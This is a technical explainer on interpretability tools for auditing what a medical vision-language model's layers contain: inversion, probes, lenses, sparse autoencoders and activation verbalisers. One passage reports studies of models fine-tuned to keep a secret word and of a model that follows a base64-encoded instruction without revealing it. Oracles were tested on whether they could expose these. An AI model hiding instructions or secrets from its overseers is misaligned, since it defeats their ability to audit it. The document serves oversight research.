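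The tests covered five networks, including SigLIP 2, a relative of the image encoder in MedGemma. CLIP, a separate vision model, assigned 79% to 81% of the reconstructions the same class as the original, so about one in five differed enough to change the classification. When Perera and colleagues heavily compressed one network's activations, its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but the squared pixel error of the reconstructions rose about two and a half times because the generator had to supply more of the picture. All the images were photographs, and they leave specialised domains to future work.

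An auditor can learn more from many sampled reconstructions than from one. If half of them show fluid on the lung and half don't, the activation doesn't determine whether fluid was present, at least for this decoder. Agreement among the reconstructions is weaker evidence that it does, because a strong prior can also produce agreement. In the toy example, if every training film with a sum of 10 had fluid on the left, every reconstruction would be (8, 2).

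### Using the known input

An auditor usually has the original film, and in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026) uses it to avoid choosing between candidates. Shu argues that matching an activation can't identify the image that produced it, so the inversion should follow the model's computation on that particular image. The method runs the model on the original, selects some of a layer's numbers, and works back towards the input using the gradients computed for that image. Because a gradient measures sensitivity, a linear correction fitted beforehand on other images converts it into an estimate of the earlier activation at each step. A second correction reduces the remaining error.

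The output is a picture of the structures in the film that the selected numbers respond to. Shu states explicitly that it is not a reconstruction of the film. The film influences the picture through the gradients, so a resemblance between the two doesn't prove that the selected numbers alone could reproduce the film. To control for this, Shu set the selected numbers to zero, which gave an empty picture, and selected different numbers, which gave different structures.

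Shu tested separately whether the model used what the pictures showed, by intervening on its internal features. In all 48 settings, intervening on the groups of features that most favoured the current prediction weakened that prediction more than intervening on random groups did. Only these interventions provide evidence of reliance. The inversions helped to describe what the important groups responded to.

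### Lesions drawn in and left out

These errors matter more in a chest X-ray than in a holiday photograph. Suppose layer 20 has kept the portable-scanner label but lost the base of the lung, and the auditor trains a decoder on the hospital's own films. Bedside patients often had fluid on the lung, so films with this label usually show it. The decoder therefore draws a white area at the bottom of the lung, just as the inverse networks for DETR drew a suit around a tie. A radiologist compares the reconstruction with the film and finds the same fluid in both. The auditor then concludes that the layer holds the relevant evidence, when it holds only the shortcut.

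It is at least as easy to make the opposite error and conclude that a layer lost a detail because the reconstruction omits it. A nodule 20 pixels across occupies no more than 400 of the film's 803,000 pixels, or 0.05%. Replacing it with ordinary lung would barely increase the decoder's squared error, so the decoder may never learn to draw nodules, even if the layer encodes them precisely.

*Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) proposed a control for defects in the decoder. It uses a reference model with the same architecture, whose encoder is trained to preserve the image instead of classifying it. If both reconstructions are blurred in the same way, the decoder is probably at fault. If the nodule appears in the reference reconstruction but not in the classifier's, the classifier's layer has probably lost it or encoded it in a form that is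 hard to read. The control is less helpful for the fluid, which may appear in the reference reconstruction because the encoder preserved it and in the classifier's because the decoder inferred it from the label.

A reconstruction can also have the right general character without being specific to its source. Glytsos and McFee (2026), in *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, measured these two properties separately for music. They rebuilt five-second clips from the outputs of several audio encoders, then checked whether each reconstruction was closer to its own source than to any of the other 26,366 test tracks. For VGGish, an older audio classifier, only 0.4% were, which is still about a hundred times the chance rate. Yet an automatic tagger gave the reconstruction and the source 73% of the same descriptive tags. For an encoder designed to preserve sound, 89% of reconstructions were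 closest to their own source, but the overlap in tags rose only to 85%. A radiologist who agrees that a reconstruction "shows an effusion" is making roughly the same check as the tagger, which tests general character and not whether the reconstruction matches its particular source.

A stricter test would edit the fluid out of a copy of the X-ray, changing nothing else, and run the decoder on the layer's activations for both versions. If the decoder draws fluid for both, it is inferring the fluid from something else. If it draws fluid only for the original, the layer does contain information that distinguishes the two, provided the editing left no other traces.

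### How much of its input each layer returns

Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a number. They studied nine convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier in which each layer applies small filters to one patch of its input at a time. For each layer, they took the patches that the filters receive, computed the layer's output, and fitted a linear decoder to rebuild the patches. They define recoverability as

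$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{variance of the input patches}}$$

and calculate it on patches from images that the decoder did not train on. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1.0 at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the final layer. These figures exclude layers whose filters cover a single position. In MobileNetV2, recoverability fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last layer to 0.79 in the last.

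The low values may not reflect anything the networks learned, because any layer that outputs fewer numbers than it receives is likely to lose information. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with random weights, keeping the layer's shape and the input patches the same. Slightly less of the input was recoverable from trained layers than from random ones in 10 of the 13 models compared, which included four trained on smaller images. The average difference ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, so how much of the input could be recovered depended mostly on the layer's shape and the patches it received.

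Compression predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. The researchers defined a layer's compression ratio as the number of independent directions that account for 98% of the variance in the patches, divided by the layer's number of outputs per patch. Four ResNet50 layers with identical dimensions had compression ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively. Recoverability was highest in the layer with the lowest ratio. When the ratio was below 1, almost all of the input could be recovered at any depth. Depth was a strong predictor in VGG16, where all the layers are of one type, but not in ResNet50, where narrowing and widening layers alternate.

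These values are lower bounds on how well each layer's own input, not the original image, can be reconstructed. A squared-error measure gives most weight to whatever varies most, so a reconstruction could score 0.95 and still miss every nodule. In the running example, the results suggest that detail is more likely to be lost in the averaging step before the adapter than in the language decoder after it. Gemma 3 4B's decoder has 2,560 numbers per position in all 34 layers, so it has no obvious bottleneck.

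Recovering an input from an activation is also weak evidence that the activation is in its normal state. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to activations before inverting them. In the lower layers of VGG19, inversion recovered images almost intact even when the noisy activation had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original. Among text models, BERT and OPT-350m gave similar results in their lower layers, but GPT-2 did not.

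Onoo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A layer with many more numbers than an image needs stores the same information many times, and random noise rarely damages all the copies in the same way. They call the largest disturbance that still allows recovery the "representation size", and found it to be larger for images that VGG19 classified correctly than for ones it got wrong, though they compared only eight of each. Unlike the toy example, where many images can share one activation, this result involves many activations that reconstruct to the same image. The later layers may not respond to all these activations in the same way, so a clean reconstruction doesn't show that the rest of the model could still read the film.

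### Recovering a note word for word

Text is different because a note consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a decoder cannot average possible tokens into an intermediate one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation in a standard language model, even at the last position alone. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

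Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by treating the distance between two different prompts' last activations as a function of the model's weights. The function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They construct one setting of the weights for which the two activations differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of making the activations identical. They also show that a training step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a set of volume zero, so the activations still differ with probability one after any finite number of training steps.

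Computers round their numbers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real models. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last-position activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no identical pairs. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) likewise found no identical activations at full precision or after rounding to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits made some activations identical, mostly in deeper layers. The activations of the most similar prompts also got closer together as the text got longer, so similar long patient files are harder to tell apart than similar short notes.

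The recovery algorithm, called SIPIT, uses the fact that a language model processes text from left to right. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. With the activations of one layer at all positions, it works as follows:

1. Try candidates for the first token, run the model on each, and stop at the one whose activation matches the recorded one.
2. Keep that token, try candidates for the second, and compare the activations at the second position.
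3. Continue to the end of the text.

For a note of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,255, this takes at most about 13 million trials, whereas testing every possible note would take about $10^{511}$. The algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, and in tests on Llama 3.1 8B it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Some of those prompts were random strings of tokens, for which knowledge of normal language would not help. The algorithm also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts from each of two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits.

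SIPIT needs the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the last position's activations alone determine the whole text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the text from them to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute, which is another example of the gap between total and usable information.

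### Why perfect recovery is bad news for an auditor

Suppose the auditor runs SIPIT on layer 20 and gets back the whole knee note, including the word "effusion". If the model copied its answer from the note, SIPIT returns every word. If the model ignored the note and read the film, SIPIT also returns every word. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{note recovered} \mid \text{model used it})}{P(\text{note recovered} \mid \text{model ignored it})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

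A ratio of 1 means the result should not change the auditor's opinion. A method that sometimes failed could be more informative if it failed more often for content the model ignores.

Nikolaou and colleagues present injectivity as a sound basis for interpretability, because if a method fails to find some part of the prompt, the failure can't be due to missing information. That is correct, but for the same reason, recovering part of the prompt doesn't show that it mattered to the answer, since the information is there either way. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) lists as an open question how the recoverable signal relates to the directions a model uses for prediction.

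*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that a model's output probabilities are almost surely injective too. Changing any word of the knee note, even the name of the clinic, would then change the probability of "pleural effusion", though perhaps only in the twentieth decimal place. If any change counted as reliance, every model would rely on every word it receives. Auditors therefore have to measure how large the change is, as in the two-by-two test, where the effect was 4.1 for the note and 0.7 for the scan.

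Nikolaou and colleagues proved their theorem for text and left open whether it holds for multimodal models, so the auditor will probably not be able to reconstruct the film and the note equally well. The auditor may recover the note exactly and the film only as a blur. This would not show that the model relied on the note, because the difference has other explanations. SIPIT can test each token for an exact match, but a film has far too many possible versions to test this way, and its patches have already passed through an averaging step.

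Inversion is still useful for ruling out evidence. If the adapter's 256 output lists were identical for a film with fluid and the same film without it, the fluid could not affect the answer. An auditor can check this by comparing the lists directly, without reconstructing the film's 803,000 pixels.

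## Checking a layer for contents chosen in advance

An auditor who only wants to know whether layer 20 still contains the fluid on the lung can test for that finding without reconstructing the whole X-ray. This takes less work and avoids the risk that a decoder will fill in plausible details that the layer doesn't contain. The test needs a list of possible contents, fixed before the auditor looks at the case, and it can't detect anything missing from that list. For a probe, the list is a single property. For a lens, it is the model's own vocabulary, and for a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of features learned from other inputs.

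### A probe for fluid on the lung

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a layer's activations. Most probes are linear. If $a$ is an activation from layer $k$, a linear probe for an effusion computes

$$P_k(\text{effusion} \mid a) = \sigma(w_k \cdot a + b_k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b_k$, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. For Gemma 3 4B, this takes 2,560 weights and one constant.

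To train the probe, the auditor runs the model on a few thousand films that radiologists have labelled, records layer 20's activation for each, and adjusts the probe's weights until it gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The auditor then tests the probe on films from new patients. Training a separate probe for each of the 34 layers gives a curve of how easily the fluid can be decoded at each depth. Each probe estimates what Xu and colleagues call usable information, which here is the information about the fluid that a linear rule can extract from the layer.

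The auditor also has to choose which positions to read. The film occupies 256 positions, and averaging them may dilute the signal from a small finding. The model picks its answer at the last position, so reading that position shows what information has reached it. Information about fluid may never reach it, even when it is easy to decode from the positions over the lung.

A probe can learn any feature that predicts the answer it is trained to give. A probe for fluid may therefore detect the portable-scanner label instead, as may a decoder trained on the hospital's own films, so the test films should include plenty of portable films without fluid and ordinary films with it.

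Stronger probes cause a different problem because they can compute the answer themselves. Suppose a layer contains just two numbers, one for each lung base, which are +1 if that base is bright and −1 if it is dark, and all four combinations are equally common. The auditor trains a probe to detect whether exactly one base is bright. A linear probe can be right on at most three of the four combinations. A small network with a hidden layer can multiply the two numbers and be right every time, since the product is −1 only when the sides differ. But its success doesn't show that the model ever compares the two sides. In the extreme case, the probe could be a complete chest X-ray classifier applied to the raw film, and its accuracy would show only that the film contains the evidence.

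### Random labels and untrained networks

Even a linear probe, given 2,560 numbers per film, can perfectly fit any labels for up to 2,561 films, including random labels, barring coincidences in those numbers. Its accuracy on its training films is therefore uninformative unless there are many more films than that.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned random labels into a standard check. They were probing a language model for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by memorising them. They defined

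$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

Probes with a hidden layer did about as well as linear probes on the real tags but much better on the random ones, so their selectivity was lower. Their high accuracy on parts of speech was therefore weaker evidence about the language model.

For X-rays, an auditor could give each patient a random label, train the probe on one film from each patient and test it on another from the same patient. Memorising patients can't help the probe with patients it hasn't seen, so this control matters most when the same patients appear in the training and test sets.

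Another control replaces the model with an untrained copy with the same architecture but random weights, as Spiridonov and colleagues did when measuring recoverability. Random weights still pass on much of a film's pattern of light and dark. Suppose half the films in a test set show fluid, and the probe scores 84% on the trained model and 78% on the untrained one. Without the control, the auditor would credit the model with 34 points above chance, although only six of those points come from anything it learned.

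### Contents that the task doesn't need

A probe can pass both controls and still detect something the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using training sets in which a grammatical property, such as the tense of the main verb, never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from the trained models well above chance.

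Much of this came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers the models started with for each word. Earlier training on other text had filled them with grammatical information. But the embeddings didn't explain all of it. In a set of artificial tasks, Ravichander and colleagues varied a property at random, independently of the correct answer, and the models still encoded it well above chance.

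A medical vision-language model is even more likely to carry content it doesn't need, because its image encoder computes the same lists of numbers whatever the question is. Traces of fluid should be present even when the question is about a fracture. Finding them in layer 20 is therefore only weak evidence that the model relied on them, just as recovering the whole knee note was. For example, Kale and Bajwa could detect a pneumothorax in their model's activations even though it had no visible effect on the answer.

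Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, found a similar gap in dermatology. They compared MedGemma-4B with its own image encoder, MedSigLIP, on photographs of skin conditions. The encoder was trained to match images with text, so it can classify a photograph without any further training by finding the closest condition name. They also trained linear probes on the encoder's output with eight labelled examples per condition. The percentages of correct diagnoses were:

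| Images | Full model | Encoder, no labels | Encoder with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 16.5 | 24.2 | 28.7 |
| eSkinHealth | 13.4 | 26.5 | 38.8 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16.7 | 28.4 | 38.4 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 46.9 | 55.4 | 53.3 |
| Chest X-rays (five classes) | 36.1 | not tested | 59.3 |

The column without labels is the most important because a probe gets examples that the full model doesn't, which could explain the probe's advantage. The encoder alone got no such examples and still beat the full model by 10.26 points on average. For the chest X-rays there is only the probe's result, so that gap is harder to interpret.

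The encoder's output must therefore contain diagnostic information that the full model fails to turn into correct answers. Part of the difficulty seems to be connecting a disease's name with its appearance. When Wang and colleagues added a correct description of each condition to the prompt, accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k rose from 16.7% to 24.0%. Attaching the descriptions to the wrong conditions lowered it to 12.7%, and generic text of the same length made no difference.

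They also covered the lesion in 200 photographs and asked for a diagnosis. MedGemma-4B still gave one in 88% of cases, and its default was basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The prompt probably made this worse, since it asked for the most likely condition from a list and offered no way to decline. When told to describe the visible lesion before choosing, the model abstained in 72% of cases instead of 12%. The share of attention going to image positions also rose, from 2.85% to 3.98% on Fitzpatrick17k. But attention only measures how heavily the model weights the numbers from a position, and those numbers may not affect the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that showing the model causally relied on the image would take further interventions.

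### Translating a layer into the model's vocabulary

A probe's weights come from the auditor's labels and have no necessary connection to the rest of the model. Lenses instead use the model's own machinery for producing words. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by a table $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier activation, as if the layers in between didn't exist:

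$$\text{logit lens}(a) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(a)\big)$$

Here, norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method takes one activation and returns a ranked list of tokens. If "effusion" is near the top at layer 20, the auditor counts it as readable there. The method needs no labels or training and works reasonably well in late layers, but it fails in earlier ones, which may represent the same content in different directions.

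The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), corrects for this with a separate linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output much better than the logit lens does. This can be a drawback in an audit, because an auditor who already has the answer learns little from an early prediction of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested lenses on a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, which requires the model to identify the planet as Mars and then recall that Mars is red. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from about 38% of the way through the model, but never ranked "Mars" first at any layer.

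Gurnee and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. In this case it records how much each number in the final activation changes when one number in layer $k$ changes slightly. They computed these tables on 1,000 prompts, for each position $t$ and every position $t'$ from there onwards, and averaged them into one table per layer:

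$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial a_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial a_{k,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(a) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_k a)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_k$ leaves its input unchanged. Averaging over prompts matters because a table from a single prompt would mix a content's general tendency to produce a word with its particular role in that prompt. On the planet question, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths.

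The J-lens also recovered more of the intermediate words than the other two lenses on all six types of prompt tested, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. Removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate word disturbed the answers to multi-step questions about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. This partly answers the objection from Ravichander and colleagues, because the J-lens identifies directions that generally affect the model's output. But that effect is an average, so a direction that usually makes the model more likely to output "effusion" may have had no effect in the case the auditor is checking.

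### Where lenses misread

J-lens readings are mostly noise in about the first third of a model, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the early layers lack content that can be put into words or the lens fails to detect it. Results from a later variant, the R-lens, suggest that the J-lens misses at least some of this content. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* describes the variant, which limits the build-up of errors by treating some of the model's nonlinear steps as constants when it works backwards. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" was among the R-lens results at layer 2 but did not appear in the J-lens results until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

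However, the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, and *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found the J-lens worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers of that small model. An auditor of a 4-billion-parameter model should first try several lenses on inputs whose contents are known, because the newest may not be the best.

The text used to fit a lens also affects its results. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese gave words in different languages for the same activation. By the same reasoning, a lens fitted on ordinary web text might give an everyday word for a radiological finding.

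Most lenses can return only single tokens, so they can't return a phrase like "pleural effusion". If "effusion" alone ranks high, the effusion could be in the chest or the knee. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) addresses this with Concept Lens, which takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, has the model complete each one into a phrase, and scores each phrase by how closely its activation matches the one under study. For example, if the J-lens gives "black", Concept Lens can test "black hole". An earlier alternative, Template Lens, requires the auditor to supply the phrases.

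The researchers tested the methods on 2,400 prompts that depend on an unstated phrase. Concept Lens had the right phrase in its top ten for 23.1% to 61.9% of prompts, depending on the model and the underlying lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, the range was 80.2% to 98.8%. Most failures therefore came from candidate lists that lacked the right phrase, not from poor scoring. The method also uses the prompt's text to find candidates, so the note about the knee would influence which phrases it considers for the film.

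A word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model isn't using the content. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. The word "past" never appeared in the J-lens results, although the predictions were in the correct tense. When they instead asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared at positions in the same passage. The model evidently used the tense both times, but the lens detected it only when the model had to name it.

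### Lenses on image positions

Image positions are harder to translate because the model never produces a word there. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared three methods on 15 vision-language models. Besides the logit lens, they used an embedding lens, which looks for the closest match among the model's input tokens, and their own LatentLens. This compares an image activation with a large store of activations that the language model produced while processing about three million image captions. An activation over a building might match the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. These are the average results, with those of Gong and colleagues for comparison:

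| Method | Tested on | Counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | image positions | one of five words fits the image | 24% |
| Embedding lens | image positions | one of five words fits the image | 32% |
| LatentLens | image positions | one of five words fits the image | 68% |
| Template Lens | text prompts | unstated phrase in top ten | 21.7% |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | text prompts | unstated phrase in top ten | 36.6% |
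| Concept Lens with R-lens | text prompts | unstated phrase in top ten | 54.5% |

The 68% is based on GPT-5's judgement of whether the words fitted, so it is not an accuracy in the ordinary sense. GPT-5 accepted a word if it named something at that spot, something conceptually related, or something elsewhere in the image. Its judgements agreed substantially with people's, but a radiologist needs "effusion" to refer to the base of the lung and not just somewhere on the film. The captions describe everyday photographs, so for X-rays, an auditor would need to build the store from radiology reports. The verbalization lens, from *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026), did as well as LatentLens or better on four models, again according to a language-model judge.

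*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) adapted the J-lens to images by computing sensitivities from the image encoder through the adapter and the whole decoder. The same uninformative words ranked highest for different images because the activations share a large common component. Subtracting the average activation of ordinary photographs revealed the words specific to each image. For a chest X-ray, subtracting that average would probably leave in what all X-rays share, so the auditor should subtract the average activation of normal chest X-rays instead.

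Some studies avoid the long list of words. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) scores each square of a picture for two words, such as "dog" and "grass", and labels the square with the higher-scoring word. The resulting maps are easy to understand, but every square gets one of the two words even if neither fits. If an auditor compared "effusion" with "lung", a square showing a pacemaker would be labeled as one or the other.

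### Dictionaries of learned features

A sparse autoencoder builds its list from the activations themselves. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally with each direction standing for one recognisable thing. Its encoder computes a strength for every entry and sets all but the largest to zero, and its decoder adds the surviving directions back together:

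$$f = S(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

Here, $S$ keeps the strongest entries, $f$ is the list of strengths, and $\hat{a}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{a}$ and $a$ over a large set of inputs. It doesn't specify what the entries should represent, so someone has to work that out afterwards.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics built this step into a vision model in *CFM*. They start from CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with text, and smooth its output so that similar regions have similar activations. A sparse autoencoder then describes each patch with about 12 of 8,192 concepts. Training requires the first part of this dictionary of concepts to rebuild the activation as well as it can by itself, so the early entries tend to be broad and the later ones specific. If one concept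 is nearly always active where another is, the researchers treat the first as more general, as "turtle" is to "leatherback turtle".

CLIP represents text and images in the same space, so a concept's name can be the word from a large vocabulary whose representation is closest to the concept's direction. This worked well for broad concepts but badly for specific ones, whose directions contain only what the broad concept leaves out. Adding the broad concept's direction to the specific one's before searching for a name improved the results.

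In a user study of about 1,000 concepts, people looked at the images that activated each concept most strongly and rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent. A classifier using the concepts was slightly less accurate than a linear probe on ordinary CLIP, scoring 78.9% compared with 80.2% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also connected the concept layer to a small language model that writes captions. When they removed the concept "cake", the caption no longer mentioned the cake but still mentioned the drink. The captioning model receives the image through the concept layer, so the concepts help produce the caption rather than separately describe it. To get this advantage, a hospital would have to use a model built this way, since adding a dictionary to a finished model would not provide it. Wittenmayer and colleagues leave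 answering questions about images to future work. The press release, idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), uses the example of a malignant mole to explain why such tools matter, but the dictionary was trained on images from the web and the main experiments use everyday scenes.

A dictionary may have no entry for fluid on the lung (pleural effusion), because training favours entries that reduce the error on many images, and few pictures on the web show this condition. The autoencoder may then represent the fluid with other entries, perhaps those for fog or white cloth, or leave it out, in which case the fluid remains only in the difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$. A probe trained on that difference would be a good check. A bigger dictionary isn't an easy solution. In a comparison using another version of CLIP, going from 8,192 to about 16,000 concepts left ImageNet accuracy at 78.6%,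 while one measure of how consistently the concepts correspond to the same image content fell from 0.465 to 0.418.

A feature may have a misleading name even if it is active at the right place. People usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it, but two features that respond to the same films may have different effects later in the model. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each feature by both the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, including those it promotes indirectly through later parts of the model.

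### Whose effusion is it?

Suppose a probe, a lens and a learned feature all correctly find "effusion" at the last position of layer 20. The film shows an effusion in the chest, and the note mentions one in the knee. If the model represents both along the same direction, a reading along that direction gives only their sum. The reading is the same whether the film contributes 3 and the note 0, or the film 0 and the note 3.

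Text and images share directions for at least some concepts. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, took Gemma 3 4B's activation for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average over 100 other words. They then started with a plain grey picture and adjusted its pixels until its activation pointed in the same direction as the word's. If GPT-5, which played no part in making the picture, could recognise Jupiter in it, the text and image directions had to share something meaningful.

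At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations when told the category. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals. None of the 13 categories was medical, so "effusion" remains untested. Wybitul and colleagues point out that a failure to recognise a picture wouldn't show that images and text use separate directions, because the search for the picture may have failed. LatentLens successfully describes image positions by their resemblance to text, which is further evidence that images and text share directions.

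The simplest precaution is to look where information from the film and the note hasn't yet mixed. The image encoder processes only the film, so the version of the J-lens that Huang and Wang apply to it can't pick up the note. The film's positions in the decoder are also unaffected by the note if the film comes first and each position can use only earlier ones. If the note comes first, the position for a square over the lung may already contain the word "effusion" from the clinic's note. Auditors should record the order of the inputs, and put the film first if they can.

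This doesn't help at the last position, which draws on everything. There the auditor can repeat the two-by-two test from before, this time recording the probe's score ($w_k \cdot a + b_k$) instead of the model's answer. With invented scores:

| | Note mentions knee effusion | Note mentions only a sprain |
|---|---|---|
| Film with fluid | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Film without fluid | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Changing the film moves the score by 0.8 and changing the note moves it by 2.8, so most of the "effusion" in this layer came from the mention of the knee in the note. A probe trained on films with their matching reports is especially likely to give this result, because it may have learned to detect the text. Training the probe on films alone and running it on notes alone would show whether it also responds to text.

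## Having a language model describe a layer in sentences

An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and describes it in ordinary language, so the auditor doesn't need a list of possible contents. Its sentences could show whether an effusion is in the chest or the knee, which a single word from a lens rarely does. But a language model can write a convincing sentence about a chest X-ray from very little information, and the auditor can't tell from the sentence which parts came from the activation.

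### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave extra training to copies of four language models so that each copy could answer questions about the original model's activations. They call these copies activation oracles. To question layer 20, the auditor writes a prompt containing the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Which part of the body is this about?" The oracle runs normally through its second layer. At each placeholder, the software then adds the recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$:

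$$h' = h + \|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction scales $v$ to length 1, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ gives it the length of $h$, so activations from any layer enter at the same strength. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

The training set has about a million examples, and the right answer to each comes from existing text or labels. Some questions ask about a hidden instruction, such as what tone the assistant takes when told to act like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a movie review is positive. The rest ask for up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations. This last kind trains the oracle to recover the prompt itself, so an oracle that correctly describes the knee note may only have recovered it from the prompt.

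Reporting something that the prompt doesn't contain is harder. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B received an instruction in base64, a standard encoding that looks like random letters, and followed it without revealing it. The oracle scored 59% on this test, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. It had trained only on the original models' activations, so it could not have memorised the secrets. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tests, it did worse than having the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is", which needs no access to the layers.

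The question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on a narrower set of questions and found that simply rewording the questions changed the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). When they asked one oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, its answer included a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. An auditor who asks "Is there fluid on the lung?" should therefore give a "yes" less weight than an unprompted mention of fluid.

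### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces unprompted descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, build one from two copies of the target model. It processes an activation in four steps:

1. The software records the activation $h$ at one position of one layer and scales it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the activation verbaliser (AV), receives a fixed prompt asking for a description. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one token in this prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$, usually four or five short passages.
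3. The second copy, the activation reconstructor (AR), has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description without seeing $h$, and a learned linear map converts its final activation into a reconstruction of $h$.
4. Training compares the reconstruction with the original and adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between them.

The objective is the average of this distance over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which has the same form as the recoverability score for image classifiers, with $\bar h$ as the mean activation:

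$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\big], \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \bar h\|^2\big]}$$

If returning the mean gives an average error of 0.40 and the reconstructions give 0.12, the FVE is $1 - 0.12/0.40 = 0.70$.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because training can't smoothly adjust a choice of words as it can a number. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that give the smallest reconstruction errors.

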